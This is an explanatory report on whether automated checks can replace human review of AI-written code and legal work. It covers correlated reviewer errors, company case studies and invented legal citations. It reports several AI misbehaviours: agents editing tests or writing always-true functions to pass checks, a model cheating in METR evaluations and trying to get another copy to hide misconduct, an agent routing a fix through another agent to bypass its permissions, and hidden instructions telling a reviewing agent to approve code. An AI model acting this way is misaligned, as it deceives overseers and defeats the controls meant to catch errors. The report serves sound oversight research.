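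Other ideas are plausible but untested. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having someone recheck long runs of approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* proposes that permission prompts show whether the user can undo an action. A firm could test any of these by planting errors.

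## Automated checks in place of human ones

A firm can replace routine human review with a series of automated checks. How well this works depends on how many errors each check catches and whether the checks all miss the same errors.

### A pipeline without routine human review

Suppose an agent changes how an online shop calculates refunds. The first check is a set of tests that run the new code and compare its results with known right answers, such as a $40 refund for a returned $40 coat. Tests catch only the mistakes somebody thought to test for, so if nobody wrote one for gift cards, a wrong refund on a gift-card purchase gets through. An agent can also make a failing test pass by changing the test, and Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* (2026) advises people to read changes to tests more carefully than changes to code. If an AI system also wrote the tests, they may contain the same misunderstanding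 as the code. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites research in which AI-written tests mirrored the errors of the model that wrote the code.

An automated reviewer, an AI system that checks work, then reads the change and follows its effects into other files. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a one-line change to a live service that looked routine but would have broken authentication, the step that verifies a user's identity. The automated reviewer flagged it, and the engineer said afterwards that they wouldn't have caught it. Such a reviewer might detect that the refund code ignores gift cards, but it can't account for the shop's promise of free returns last week unless somebody wrote that down where it can look.

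An automated reviewer can also recognise a fault but get its cause wrong. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, described the symptom correctly 98 percent of the time on one set of short programs but named the right type of bug only 59 percent of the time. An agent that relied on the explanation could repair the wrong thing.

Next, a classifier scores the change for risk. The refund change should score high because it handles money. But a score based on a change's size and location is weak evidence of whether the code is correct, and the authentication change would have scored low on size alone. The pipeline sends a person any change that is scored high-risk or that the automated reviewer assesses with low confidence. If the reviewer misses an error with high confidence in a change scored low-risk, no person checks the code.

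The shop then releases the new code to perhaps 1 percent of its customers. A crash or a sudden jump in refunds would show up within hours, but the shop might not notice if it underpaid each customer by a few cents. If something goes wrong, the shop can go back to the old code, though this won't recover money it has already paid out.

Finally, people audit a sample of the changes that went through without them. *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, by Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, describes the company's audits. Anthropic logs every automated approval with the reasons for it, and people review a sample weighted towards risky changes. New reviewing agents start in "shadow mode", where their comments need human approval, and the security team tries to slip malicious changes past them. That test measures the catch rate only for the kinds of fault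 the team thinks of.

To see the combined effect of the stages, suppose 100 of 1,000 changes contain a serious fault. A person reviews half of the faulty changes that the automated reviewer misses and catches the fault in 60 percent of those.

| Stage | Share of remaining faults stopped | Faults left |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 50% | 50 |
| Automated reviewer | 60% | 20 |
| Human review of escalated changes | 30% | 14 |
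| Gradual release and rollback | 50% | 7 |

If people then audited one change in 20 at random, the audit itself would catch few faults, because there would be about a 70 percent chance that the sample included none of the seven that remained.

The percentages are invented, and the table is probably too optimistic. It assumes each stage is as good at catching faults that earlier stages missed as it is at catching any others, but the missed faults are likely to be harder to catch.

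The stages may also be less separate than they look. Clinton describes an agent at Anthropic that investigates faults in live services but has no permission to deploy a fix. After a model upgrade, it asked another Claude agent, which could write code, to push the fix. A human review gate caught this. Clinton concluded that when firms set limits on an agent, they have to account for the other agents it can reach.

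### Monperrus's case against mandatory human review

Monperrus made the strongest published case for this kind of pipeline in June 2026. He claims agents can serve every purpose of code review at lower cost than people can. They can read a whole file, its tests and its history, while a person usually reads only the changed lines, and they review the last change of the day as carefully as the first.

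He also claims that pairing AI authors with mandatory human reviewers will not work. Agents write code that looks right even when it is wrong, so people approve it when the tests pass. Human reviewers also can't keep up with the agents, so the queue grows and review becomes a rushed formality. He would have an independent agent review each change, with people stepping in only when an agent is uncertain or the risk crosses a set threshold.

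The evidence on automation bias and waiting times gives Monperrus some support, though exempting some changes from human review is enough to shorten a queue. He accepts this, and keeps human approval for high-risk changes and new architecture as well as regulated code. His proposal is close to what Anthropic already does, and the disagreement is mostly about where to set the threshold for human review.

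His claim that agents are ready is harder to assess, because this is a position paper with no new experiment. It relies heavily on SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix real bugs from public projects, and on which the best now resolve more than 80 percent. OpenAI had already concluded in February 2026 that SWE-bench Verified, the most widely used version, was no longer a good measure of coding ability. Its audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and at least 59 percent had tests that rejected correct solutions. The first flaw inflates scores and the second lowers them, so the 80 percent figure is hard to interpret. Even an accurate score would be weak evidence about review, because SWE-bench gives the agent a description of the bug and so doesn't test whether it can notice one, as a reviewer must.

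Monperrus answers several objections. An attacker could hide instructions in the code that tell the reviewing agent to approve it, and he says nobody has fully solved this. He also concedes that a model may overlook the security weaknesses it tends to write. His main remedy for errors that an AI reviewer misses is to require approval from several independent agents, possibly built on different models, before a change goes through, which only works if they don't miss the same errors.

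### How often checkers miss the same errors

Suppose one checker misses a share m₁ of errors and another misses m₂, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. The share of errors that both miss is

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

If two checkers each miss 20 percent of errors, the share that both miss is 0.04 + 0.16ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. That is 4 percent if their misses are independent, 12 percent if the correlation is 0.5, and 20 percent if they always miss the same errors, in which case the second checker catches nothing the first one missed.

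Adding more checkers may not help much. Checkers have a correlation of 0.5 if, for example, they behave identically on half of the errors and independently on the rest. Together, five such checkers would still miss 10 percent of errors, compared with about 0.03 percent for five fully independent ones. Adding more of them would not lower the 10 percent.

If every checker has to approve, independent checkers also hold up more good work than checkers who make the same mistakes. Suppose two reviewers each wrongly object to 10 percent of good changes. Together they hold up 10 percent of good changes if they object to the same ones, and 19 percent if their objections are independent.

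In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) tested whether AI-written programs fail independently. They repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers each wrote their own version of the same missile-defence program, this time using 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language. The 48 programs that passed an initial screening then ran on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of those inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently.

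Ron and colleagues measured the same correlation, ρ, that appears in the formula. In 158 pairs of programs from different coding agents, both programs had failures. The correlation was exactly 1 in 87 of these pairs and zero or negative in 50. Swapping one coding agent for another therefore often made no difference. Many of the programs made the same geometrical mistake. They used the circle that passes through three points when they needed the smallest circle that contains them, which is not always the same circle.

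Having three of the programs vote on each answer still reduced the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131. But more than half of the failures came from one bad program, which the other two could outvote, and the worst groups of three failed on 419 inputs.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found something similar with twelve models and 224 programming problems. Having five programs vote raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 percent of the improvement that independent failures would have given. The figure dropped below 30 percent when all the programs came from one model, so using different models recovers some of the lost benefit.

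Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had guessed at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. When some models were used to grade others, they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. As models improve, they will make fewer errors, but a second model may catch a smaller share of them.

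Forecasts by AI systems are even more alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models from different companies on 568 questions, compared with about 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. If the same correlation applied to two reviewers that each miss 20 percent of errors, about 16 percent of errors would get past both. The correlation may well not apply to reviewers, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong at once and a bug doesn't have that effect on reviewers.

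These studies tested models on writing programs, answering questions and making forecasts. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested them on reviewing work. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of AI-written code, tutorials and presentation scripts, then had the model that wrote them and three others look for errors. Two separate reviews by the original model together found 43 percent of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model together found 57 percent.

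However, two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest of the other models, did about as well as the mixed pair. The gain may therefore have come from adding a better reviewer rather than a different one. Song also found that when the same model reviewed twice, only 52 percent of the errors it caught appeared in both reviews, so running a reviewer again can turn up new errors. Even the mixed pair missed 43 percent of the planted errors. The study is one researcher's preprint, and he excluded one set of reviews because he couldn't confirm where the data came from.

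Results from working software can look much better. Osmani describes an engineer who ran four commercial review tools on 146 pull requests. Of the 617 places they flagged, 93 percent were flagged by only one tool. Each tool added comments the others didn't, which Osmani takes as a strong argument for using different reviewers. But some of those comments may have been false alarms, and the count excludes bugs that all four tools missed, so it doesn't show how often the tools miss the same bugs.

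### What Anthropic's automated reviewer would have caught

Anthropic tested its automated reviewer on its own past mistakes and estimated that a Claude review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents before they reached users. The company's engineers had missed all of these bugs, which is a good reason to add an automated reviewer to the existing checks.

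Claude would have caught a third of the bugs behind the incidents, but this is a much weaker reason to remove human reviewers than to add Claude alongside them. The analysis included only bugs that human checks had missed, so it doesn't measure how many bugs people catch. To justify replacing people, Anthropic would also need to know how many of the bugs that people catch would get past Claude. Claude would still have missed the other two-thirds of the incident bugs, and the analysis leaves out faults that never caused a noticed incident.

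Anthropic also doesn't say how many false alarms the reviewer raised in this test. Osmani reports that in ordinary use, the company's engineers mark fewer than 1 percent of the reviewer's findings as incorrect, though they may ignore some findings without marking them. He also reports that about 49 percent of the findings from CodeRabbit, a popular review tool, were correct on an independent benchmark.

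Testing on past bugs may also have made the task easier. Clinton says Anthropic's reviewing agents can look up information about earlier incidents, but neither account specifies whether they could do so in this test. If they could, they may have had hints about the bugs they were looking for.

Clinton offers some evidence from outside Anthropic. Intercom, a software firm, approves 19 percent of its pull requests automatically, and it doubled its deployments while downtime from faulty changes fell by 35 percent. These results are encouraging, but Anthropic is reporting a customer's figures, which don't separate the effect of automatic approval from that of Intercom's other changes.

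Human review can also come to depend on automated review. In a workflow described by O'Reilly, five to ten agents check each change first. For most changes, the human reviewer then assumes that the code works and skims for design problems, so nobody looks for bugs that the agents all missed.

### Passing the check without doing the job

An agent may find a way to pass a check without doing the work, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in the tests that METR reported in June 2026. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using methods the task forbids, to get a better score. It detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The table shows how the model's 50 percent time horizon changes depending on how the runs with cheating are treated.

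| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR doubts all three figures, but a firm that recorded only whether the tests passed would be using the figure in the last row, which is more than 20 times the estimate from METR's usual method. More tests help only if the agent can't exploit them too.

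METR found it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was easy to see, because this suggests that worse behaviour would also be noticed. It would be more worried by a future model that seemed to behave well, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI also told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct. If an agent can persuade its reviewer to cooperate, the reviewer can let through errors that it is able to spot.

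In the next study, the agents' work wasn't good enough, though they apparently did not cheat. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. For each, an agent had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and additional computing power to write a paper fit for a leading conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

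The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, without human help. The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Each agent started with sensible ideas, dropped the most ambitious ones after small tests, and settled for a weak negative result. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. Both papers also exceeded the conference's page limit, which a simple automated check would have caught.

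AI reviewers noticed that the papers were poor. A separate copy of the model reviewed the drafts over about 15 rounds and never recommended acceptance, and its final reviews identified many of the same faults as the human experts. But it listed the serious faults alongside many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the research. One outside AI tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight.

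Requiring every AI reviewer to approve, as Monperrus suggests, would have blocked both papers. Kirgis and colleagues note that the test included no good papers, so we don't know whether this rule would have let one through. They also studied only two questions, and the graders knew that an AI system had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. However, a repeat of one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same problems.

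The agents in Anthropic's weak-to-strong project did far better than those Kirgis and colleagues tested, but they had a server that scored each idea. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents a question with no score to improve, so the agents had to judge their own progress. Automated checks are least dependable for this kind of work, and even when a check correctly rejects an agent's work, the agent may not know what to do next.

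### When a computer can check a proof

A mathematician can write a theorem and its proof in the language of a proof assistant, such as Lean, which then checks that every step follows from the rules. The part that does the final checking is small and is not a language model, so it isn't prone to the same mistakes as an AI author. Nobody has to trust the author either, and even if agents submit a large number of bad proofs, rejecting them takes only computing time.

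But the proof assistant checks only the statement it is given. Suppose a firm wants proof that a program sorts lists correctly, and states the requirement as "the output is in ascending order". An agent could prove that a program meets this requirement even if the program always returns an empty list. The firm should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. A person who knows what the program is for has to notice the omission, although reading the statement usually takes much less time than reading the proof.

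For ordinary software, stating exactly what the program should do can be the hard part of proving it correct. The missile-defence specification that Ron and colleagues used was ambiguous about how to measure an angle. The two readings are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different answers under the program's rounding rule, and some of the AI-written programs failed as a result. A proof that a program followed one reading would not show that this reading was the intended one. To prove the refund change correct, the shop would first have to specify exactly what it owes every customer, including those who paid with gift cards, and that would take much of the thought a careful human reviewer puts in.

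## Programmers: how much code ships without a human reading it

Nobody knows what share of new code ships without a person reading it, partly because companies rarely publish their review records. The most detailed evidence is in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 at one company that opened its records to outside researchers.

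### A company that set out to double its output

The company, which He and colleagues do not name, sells customer support software to businesses and has several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer gave the engineers a year to double their productivity with AI, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company did not limit their use of AI tools, so its gains are probably larger than most firms could expect.

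The developers who adopted AI first were already far more productive than their colleagues, so comparing users with non-users would have exaggerated the benefit. The study compared each developer's monthly output before and after adopting AI, then adjusted for the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. For example, if a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26, a rise of 30 percent, while those colleagues' output rises by 10 percent, the estimated effect of AI is 1.30/1.10, or a rise of about 18 percent.

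The average developer opened 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. Output hardly changed when the company announced its target. A developer's output rose by about 12 percent when they started using AI, and kept rising as they used it more. The researchers' main estimate is that AI had raised output per developer by 46 percent by April 2026. The true effect could be smaller, since developers chose when to adopt AI, and two stricter methods gave a lower average effect that was not clearly different from zero. Whatever the cause of the increase, reviewers had to check the extra pull requests or let them through unchecked.

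### Who read the extra code

The number of pull requests across the company grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests, and the typical one grew from 35 changed lines to 61. The company used mostly automated reviewers to handle the extra work.

| Share of pull requests with | Before the shift | By April 2026 |
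|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Only silent human approval (no written comment) | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

The amount of human review rose even though the percentages fell, because the volume tripled. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 in April 2026. If the earlier shares applied in early 2025, the number that drew a human comment rose from 39 to about 65, and the number that no second person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The extra comments came from additional reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for careful review, even when the company sent them more code.

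By April 2026, at least 32 percent of this company's pull requests had no human reviewer, and 79 percent had no written comment from one. The share that no second person read properly is probably between those figures, because some reviewers read a change carefully and approve it without comment, while others approve it in a few seconds. The review records also don't show whether the author read the agent's code before submitting it.

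Reviewers were not especially lenient towards AI-written code. He et al. compared pull requests that the company had labelled as AI-written with others by the same author in the same month. After the target was set, the AI-written ones were just as likely to get a human review and drew about 9 percent more comments. Human review became thinner for all pull requests, about 90 percent of which were AI-written by the end.

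Careful review also stayed slow. Before the rise in volume, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests that received a human comment took more than about 63 hours from first edit to merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall delays fell over the same period because more changes merged without a human comment, and late in the study the company began approving some of those changes automatically.

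The automated reviewers now covered more pull requests than people did, but He and colleagues did not measure how many bugs the automated reviewers caught. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on open-source projects, and the best one caught 72 percent of known bugs. Agents did much worse on one large company's private code.

### What a steady revert rate misses

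The share of the company's pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. If the thinner review had let through many more bad changes, that share should have risen. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but there could still be a lot of slower or less visible damage.

Counting reverts misses faults that nobody notices and faults that the team fixes without undoing the change, which is tempting when an agent can write a fix in minutes. Bug-fix pull requests per developer rose to 2.6 times their earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests overall. He and colleagues had no access to the company's issue tracker, so they couldn't tell whether the developers were fixing old bugs or new ones.

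The researchers did look at what developers worked on after merging AI-written code. Within a week, developers opened a bug fix in the same repository 5.3 percentage points more often than after merging other code. But they also opened a new feature 4.8 points more often, and the difference between these two increases is too small to distinguish from chance. Developers were busier in general, with no clear sign that they were fixing the agent's mistakes. The comparison is coarse, though, because the researchers couldn't see whether a fix touched the same files as the earlier change, and they counted only fixes by the same developer.

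Harm can also grow while the failure rate stays constant. If one pull request in a hundred breaks something and the company merges three times as many, its customers run into three times as many faults. Reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times their earlier level even though reverts made up a smaller share of the work.

Some problems take longer to appear than the study lasted. Code that works today may be hard to change in three years, especially if nobody at the company has read it. The steepest rise in AI-written code came after November 2025, only a few months before the data end.

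### What the AI laboratories report

The large AI companies publish self-reported figures for how much of their code AI writes. These figures give little indication of how much of that code people read.

Anthropic's figure of more than 80 percent in May 2026 is the share of lines of code merged into production that the company can trace to Claude. Anthropic says its leaders' higher public estimate, 90 percent or more, includes scripts and experimental code. The 80 percent figure may be too low, because the tracing has gaps and some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools. An earlier estimate also depended heavily on what was counted. When the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI was writing 90 percent of the code on many teams, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* put the company-wide average for merged code closer to 50 percent.

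Counting lines also overstates the agents' share of the work, because they tend to write wordier code. If an agent takes 100 lines to do what a person would do in 50, and each does half of the tasks, the agent will have written two-thirds of the code. Anthropic itself warns that line counts measure quantity over quality.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75 percent of the company's new code. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) puts the share at 25 percent in 2024 and 50 percent in the autumn of 2025. *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Pichai also said engineers approve this code. Approval puts a person in the loop for each change, but it doesn't show how closely anyone reads the code. At the company that He and colleagues studied, people approved about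 half of all pull requests without commenting.

OpenAI has published a more useful measure of how far people have withdrawn. In September 2026 it announced an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* adds that the figure covers the previous six months. Fortune (2026) describes the four to eight hours as the agents' own working time, which would make the tasks considerably larger.

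An intervention differs from a review because the person steps in while the agent is still working. It could be a one-line hint or a complete change of plan. The six-month average also hides any recent improvement. Still, OpenAI has an incentive to make its agents look independent, so its admission that people had to help with most of these tasks is more credible than a claim of independence would be.

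### Teams that stopped reading code

A few teams routinely ship code that no human has read. The strictest example is StrongDM, whose rules forbid people to write or review code. McCarthy (2026), in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, describes how he and two colleagues started this "software factory" in July 2025. They first relied on tests, but the agents took shortcuts, such as writing a function that always returns "true" to pass a narrow test.

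The team replaced reading with what it calls scenarios. Each one describes something a user wants to do from beginning to end, and the team often stores them outside the codebase so that the coding agents can't tailor their work to them. The software runs through the scenarios many times, and a language model judges the results. The team then calculates

satisfaction = runs that would probably satisfy the user / all runs observed

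If 940 of 1,000 runs look satisfactory, the satisfaction score is 94 percent. This score suits software that itself uses language models, because the same request can succeed on one run and fail on the next.

StrongDM also has working copies of six outside services that its software depends on, including the chat program Slack and the login service Okta. The real services limit how often a program can contact them, and some failures would be dangerous to test on live accounts. With the copies, the team can run thousands of scenarios an hour. McCarthy says engineers could always have built such copies, but it wasn't worth the money before agents.

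The obvious weakness is that the copy of Slack may contain the same misunderstanding as the code that uses it. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* points out that no person reviewed the code, wrote the test or built the replica. Willison saw a demonstration of the team's work, so the factory does produce something, but McCarthy's post gives no defect rate, satisfaction scores or comparison with reviewed code.

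The factory isn't cheap either. McCarthy advises spending at least $1,000 a day on AI for each engineer. The company that He and colleagues studied was spending $856 a month per developer on Claude Code by April 2026, or about $19 per pull request. If an engineer costs $100 an hour, $1,000 a day would pay for ten hours of code reading, so the factory's main gain would have to come from producing much more software much faster, rather than from saving on reviewers' wages.

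OpenAI ran a less strict experiment and reported more of the results. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team that built a software product in five months without writing any code by hand. The team started in August 2025 with three engineers and an empty repository, and later grew to seven engineers. The agents produced about a million lines of code in roughly 1,500 pull requests. To read it all, each engineer would have had to read about 2,000 lines every working day.

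People on this team may review pull requests but don't have to. An agent reviews its own change, asks other agents for reviews, and keeps revising until they all approve. Custom checks enforce rules about how the parts of the program may depend on one another. Each agent can start its own copy of the program, operate it through a browser and read its logs. In the most automated cases, an agent reproduces a bug, records a video of it, writes the fix, records a second video and merges the change, asking a person only when the decision needs judgment.

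The engineers still set priorities, turn users' feedback into acceptance criteria and check the outcome. Lopopolo calls this staying in the loop, but the engineers are mostly "on the loop", meaning they supervise the work without having to approve each change. He also reports that human capacity to test the finished product became the bottleneck, so removing one human check moved the delay to another.

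Unread code gradually got worse because the agents copied patterns already in the codebase, including bad ones. At first the team spent every Friday, or 20 percent of the week, cleaning up. It then wrote its preferences down as rules and set agents to look for violations and submit repairs, most of which a person can review in under a minute. Dropping review created this cleanup work, although the team seems to have automated much of it.

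Lopopolo estimates that the project took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand. He gives no defect rate and says the team doesn't know how coherent the design will remain over several years. Mistakes also mattered less in this product, an internal beta with hundreds of users at OpenAI and some outside testers. He defends merging quickly by arguing that mistakes are easy to correct when agents work so fast, but that argument depends on who is harmed before somebody corrects the mistake.

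Both teams were small and worked mostly on new software, so they could design everything around the agents, which few established companies can do. A study by He and colleagues found that adopting AI raised output by 44 percent in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12 percent in older ones, an increase too small to distinguish from no effect. Lopopolo also warns against assuming that his team's results will carry over without a similar investment. *Harness Engineering*, a response on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, suggests a more modest goal for such systems, directing people's attention to where it matters most.

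### Signs of a return to human approval

Elsewhere, people seem to be checking more of the agents' work. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, traced the review histories of public projects on GitHub. In mid-2025, more than half of merged agent-written pull requests had no human review. By early 2026 the share was close to 14 percent, about the same as for human-written pull requests.

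The opposite happened at the company with the productivity target, though the two studies share some researchers. The results may differ because the situations did. Early users of agents may have tried them on personal projects, where there was no second person to ask for a review, before agents spread to projects with established review rules. The company already had such rules when its volume tripled. Public projects can also turn away work they have no time to read, which is harder for a firm that has ordered its engineers to produce more.

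The GitHub result also depends on whether the developer who asks an agent to write code counts as a reviewer of that code. In about 40 percent of the agent-written pull requests, that developer was the only person who examined the code. Agents' code gets more independent review than people's code if these developers count as reviewers, but less if they count as authors checking their own work.

Businesses also became more cautious in the summer of 2026 about letting agents change live systems with only automated checks, according to a survey by the technology site VentureBeat. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that among organisations using autonomous agents, the share that allowed this or planned to within a year fell from 75 percent in July to 56 percent in August. The share that expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable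 future rose from 20 to 42 percent.

The August figure combines the 32 percent who already allowed some unreviewed changes by low-risk agents with the 24 percent who were working towards it. Plans are easy to revise after a bad month, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that many firms had changed their practices.

VentureBeat's survey is also small, with 140 respondents in August, about 118 of them at organisations with autonomous agents. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. The respondents were readers and panel members who chose to take part, so the sample was not random, and different people answered each month. More of the August group had the final say on buying AI, but that doesn't explain the change, since the share also fell among those decision-makers, from 88 to 61 percent.

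In the same survey, the share using OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31 to 59 percent in a single month. Companies rarely adopt new tools that quickly, which suggests that the two groups differed in other ways, so some of the fall in trust may also come from the change of respondents. A real fall is still plausible because news of the Hugging Face hack had spread in July, though the survey didn't establish why anyone had become more cautious.

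Respondents also had direct reasons to doubt automated checks. Of those whose organisations test their AI systems before release, 61 percent said that in the past year at least one system had passed its tests and then caused a failure that customers noticed. This doesn't show that a human reviewer would have caught the fault, but when VentureBeat asked which kind of spending on reliability would grow most, 30 percent chose human review and 21 percent chose automated evaluation.

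Amazon went beyond stating an intention when, after its outages, it began to require senior approval for less experienced engineers' AI-assisted code.

### What programmers think should happen

Agarwal and colleagues also studied what programmers write about this. They collected 38,709 blog posts, articles and Reddit discussions, and drew a sample of 3,100 from 2025 and 2026. They had three language models label the claims in each document, telling one to look for benefits, another to look for harms and the third to stay neutral. The researchers then worked out by hand how the claims fit together.

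Programmers disagree about much more than whether review is too slow. Some agree with Monperrus that people can leave review to AI. Others fear that developers will stop understanding their own software, or will burn out because they enjoy writing code and dislike reading it. Volunteers who run open-source projects complain that strangers send them a lot of poor AI-written code and leave them to sort it out.

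Agarwal and colleagues conclude that whether AI helps or harms software quality depends on a team's expertise and how it organises review. That would explain why one company's revert rate stayed steady while another company had outages, but the explanation still needs testing. The sample can't show how many programmers hold each view, because people with strong opinions or a product to sell write more than everyone else.

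Armin Ronacher, a programmer who writes about open-source software, argues in his essay *The Final Bottleneck* that when work arrives faster than people can handle it, a team has to limit what comes in. One project, OpenClaw, had more than 2,500 open pull requests, and many pull requests like these go out of date before anyone can merge them. Another project, Pi, automatically closes pull requests from people it doesn't already trust.

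Ronacher thinks a machine should review whatever a machine writes, so that people see only code that has passed the toughest automated check available. He doesn't believe this can replace human review, because a machine can't take responsibility and a person who takes responsibility has to understand the work. The teams at StrongDM and OpenAI reject that last requirement in practice, since they release software that nobody has read.

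Ronacher admits that the argument may not last. Before the industrial revolution, a weaver was responsible for a bad piece of cloth. In a textile mill, the factory was responsible, and it replaced the cloth. The same could happen with software if companies accept responsibility for code that none of their employees understands, and if customers are satisfied with a replacement when the code fails. He doesn't yet see how that would happen. Until it does, he expects to remain the bottleneck he says he has always been.

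## Lawyers: who must check and sign

A law firm has less freedom than a software company to drop human review, because a licensed lawyer has to answer for the firm's work no matter who or what drafted it. In American federal courts, Rule 11 requires a lawyer, or the party if there is no lawyer, to sign every filing. By signing, that person certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and believe the legal arguments have a proper basis.

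Legal errors are also harder to test for. A program can confirm in seconds that a case exists, but no test suite checks whether the case supports the argument. Some mistakes take years to surface. If a supplier's contract leaves out the usual limit on damages, neither side may notice until a delivery fails four years later. The supplier would then need the customer's agreement to add the limit, whereas a programmer can simply revert a bad change.

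### A court filing and a routine contract

When a lawyer opposes a motion to dismiss a client's lawsuit, an agent can sort the documents, search for earlier cases, draft the argument and check that each citation refers to a real case. The lawyer still has to agree on the strategy with the client, confirm the facts, read the cases and sign. Carla Wale, who directs a university law library, says in KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) that professional conduct rules require lawyers to read any case an AI tool suggests before they cite it.

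Joe Patrice, a lawyer turned journalist, told KIOS he is wary of agents that offer to do a legal job from start to finish. He thinks mistakes happen in the middle steps, and that even conscientious lawyers will miss them if they weren't involved. A lawyer who gets a finished brief from an agent may see only the cases it kept, while one who did the research herself would also know which cases she rejected and why.

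A routine confidentiality agreement needs less from a lawyer. An agent can compare the other side's draft with the company's standard terms, flag the differences and propose new wording. Somebody then decides which differences matter and what to concede. The companies themselves sign the contract, and in England and the United States a business can usually agree to one without legal advice. So it can drop legal review of its routine contracts, much as a software team exempts low-risk changes from review. If it hires a law firm to do the review, the firm's lawyers are responsible for the advice.

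### The record of invented citations

An invented citation reveals more than most errors do about whether the person who signed a filing checked it. Anyone who looked for the case would have found that it didn't exist, so the signer either skipped the check or ignored the result.

The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in June 2023. One lawyer had used ChatGPT for research, and a colleague signed the filing without checking the cases it cited, at least six of which did not exist. When the court questioned the cases, the two lawyers submitted what they said were copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

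Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, collects court decisions like this one from around the world in *AI Hallucination Cases*. He had found 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (Langham, 2026) reports that American cases rose from 11 in 2023 to 37 in 2024, and then to several hundred a year.

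| American cases | 2025 | 2026, to 27 July |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 524 | 668 |
| Filed by people representing themselves | 308 | 405 |
| Filed by lawyers | 208 | 256 |
| Court imposed a fine or other payment | 97 | 58 |
| Court referred someone for discipline | 59 | 21 |

Langham's figures don't clearly support her view that judges have run out of patience. The share of cases with a financial penalty fell from 19 to 9 percent, and the share with a disciplinary referral fell from 11 to 3 percent. The mix of lawyers and self-represented people hardly changed, so it doesn't explain the fall. Courts may not have decided the penalties in the newer cases yet.

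The most common penalties were between $1,000 and $5,000. Suppose a lawyer would need two hours to check a brief's citations, and could bill $600 for that time elsewhere. If the only risk were a $5,000 fine, skipping the check would make the lawyer more money on average whenever the chance of a fine was below 12 percent. This calculation leaves out the damage to the lawyer's reputation and the client's case, which can be much worse than the fine.

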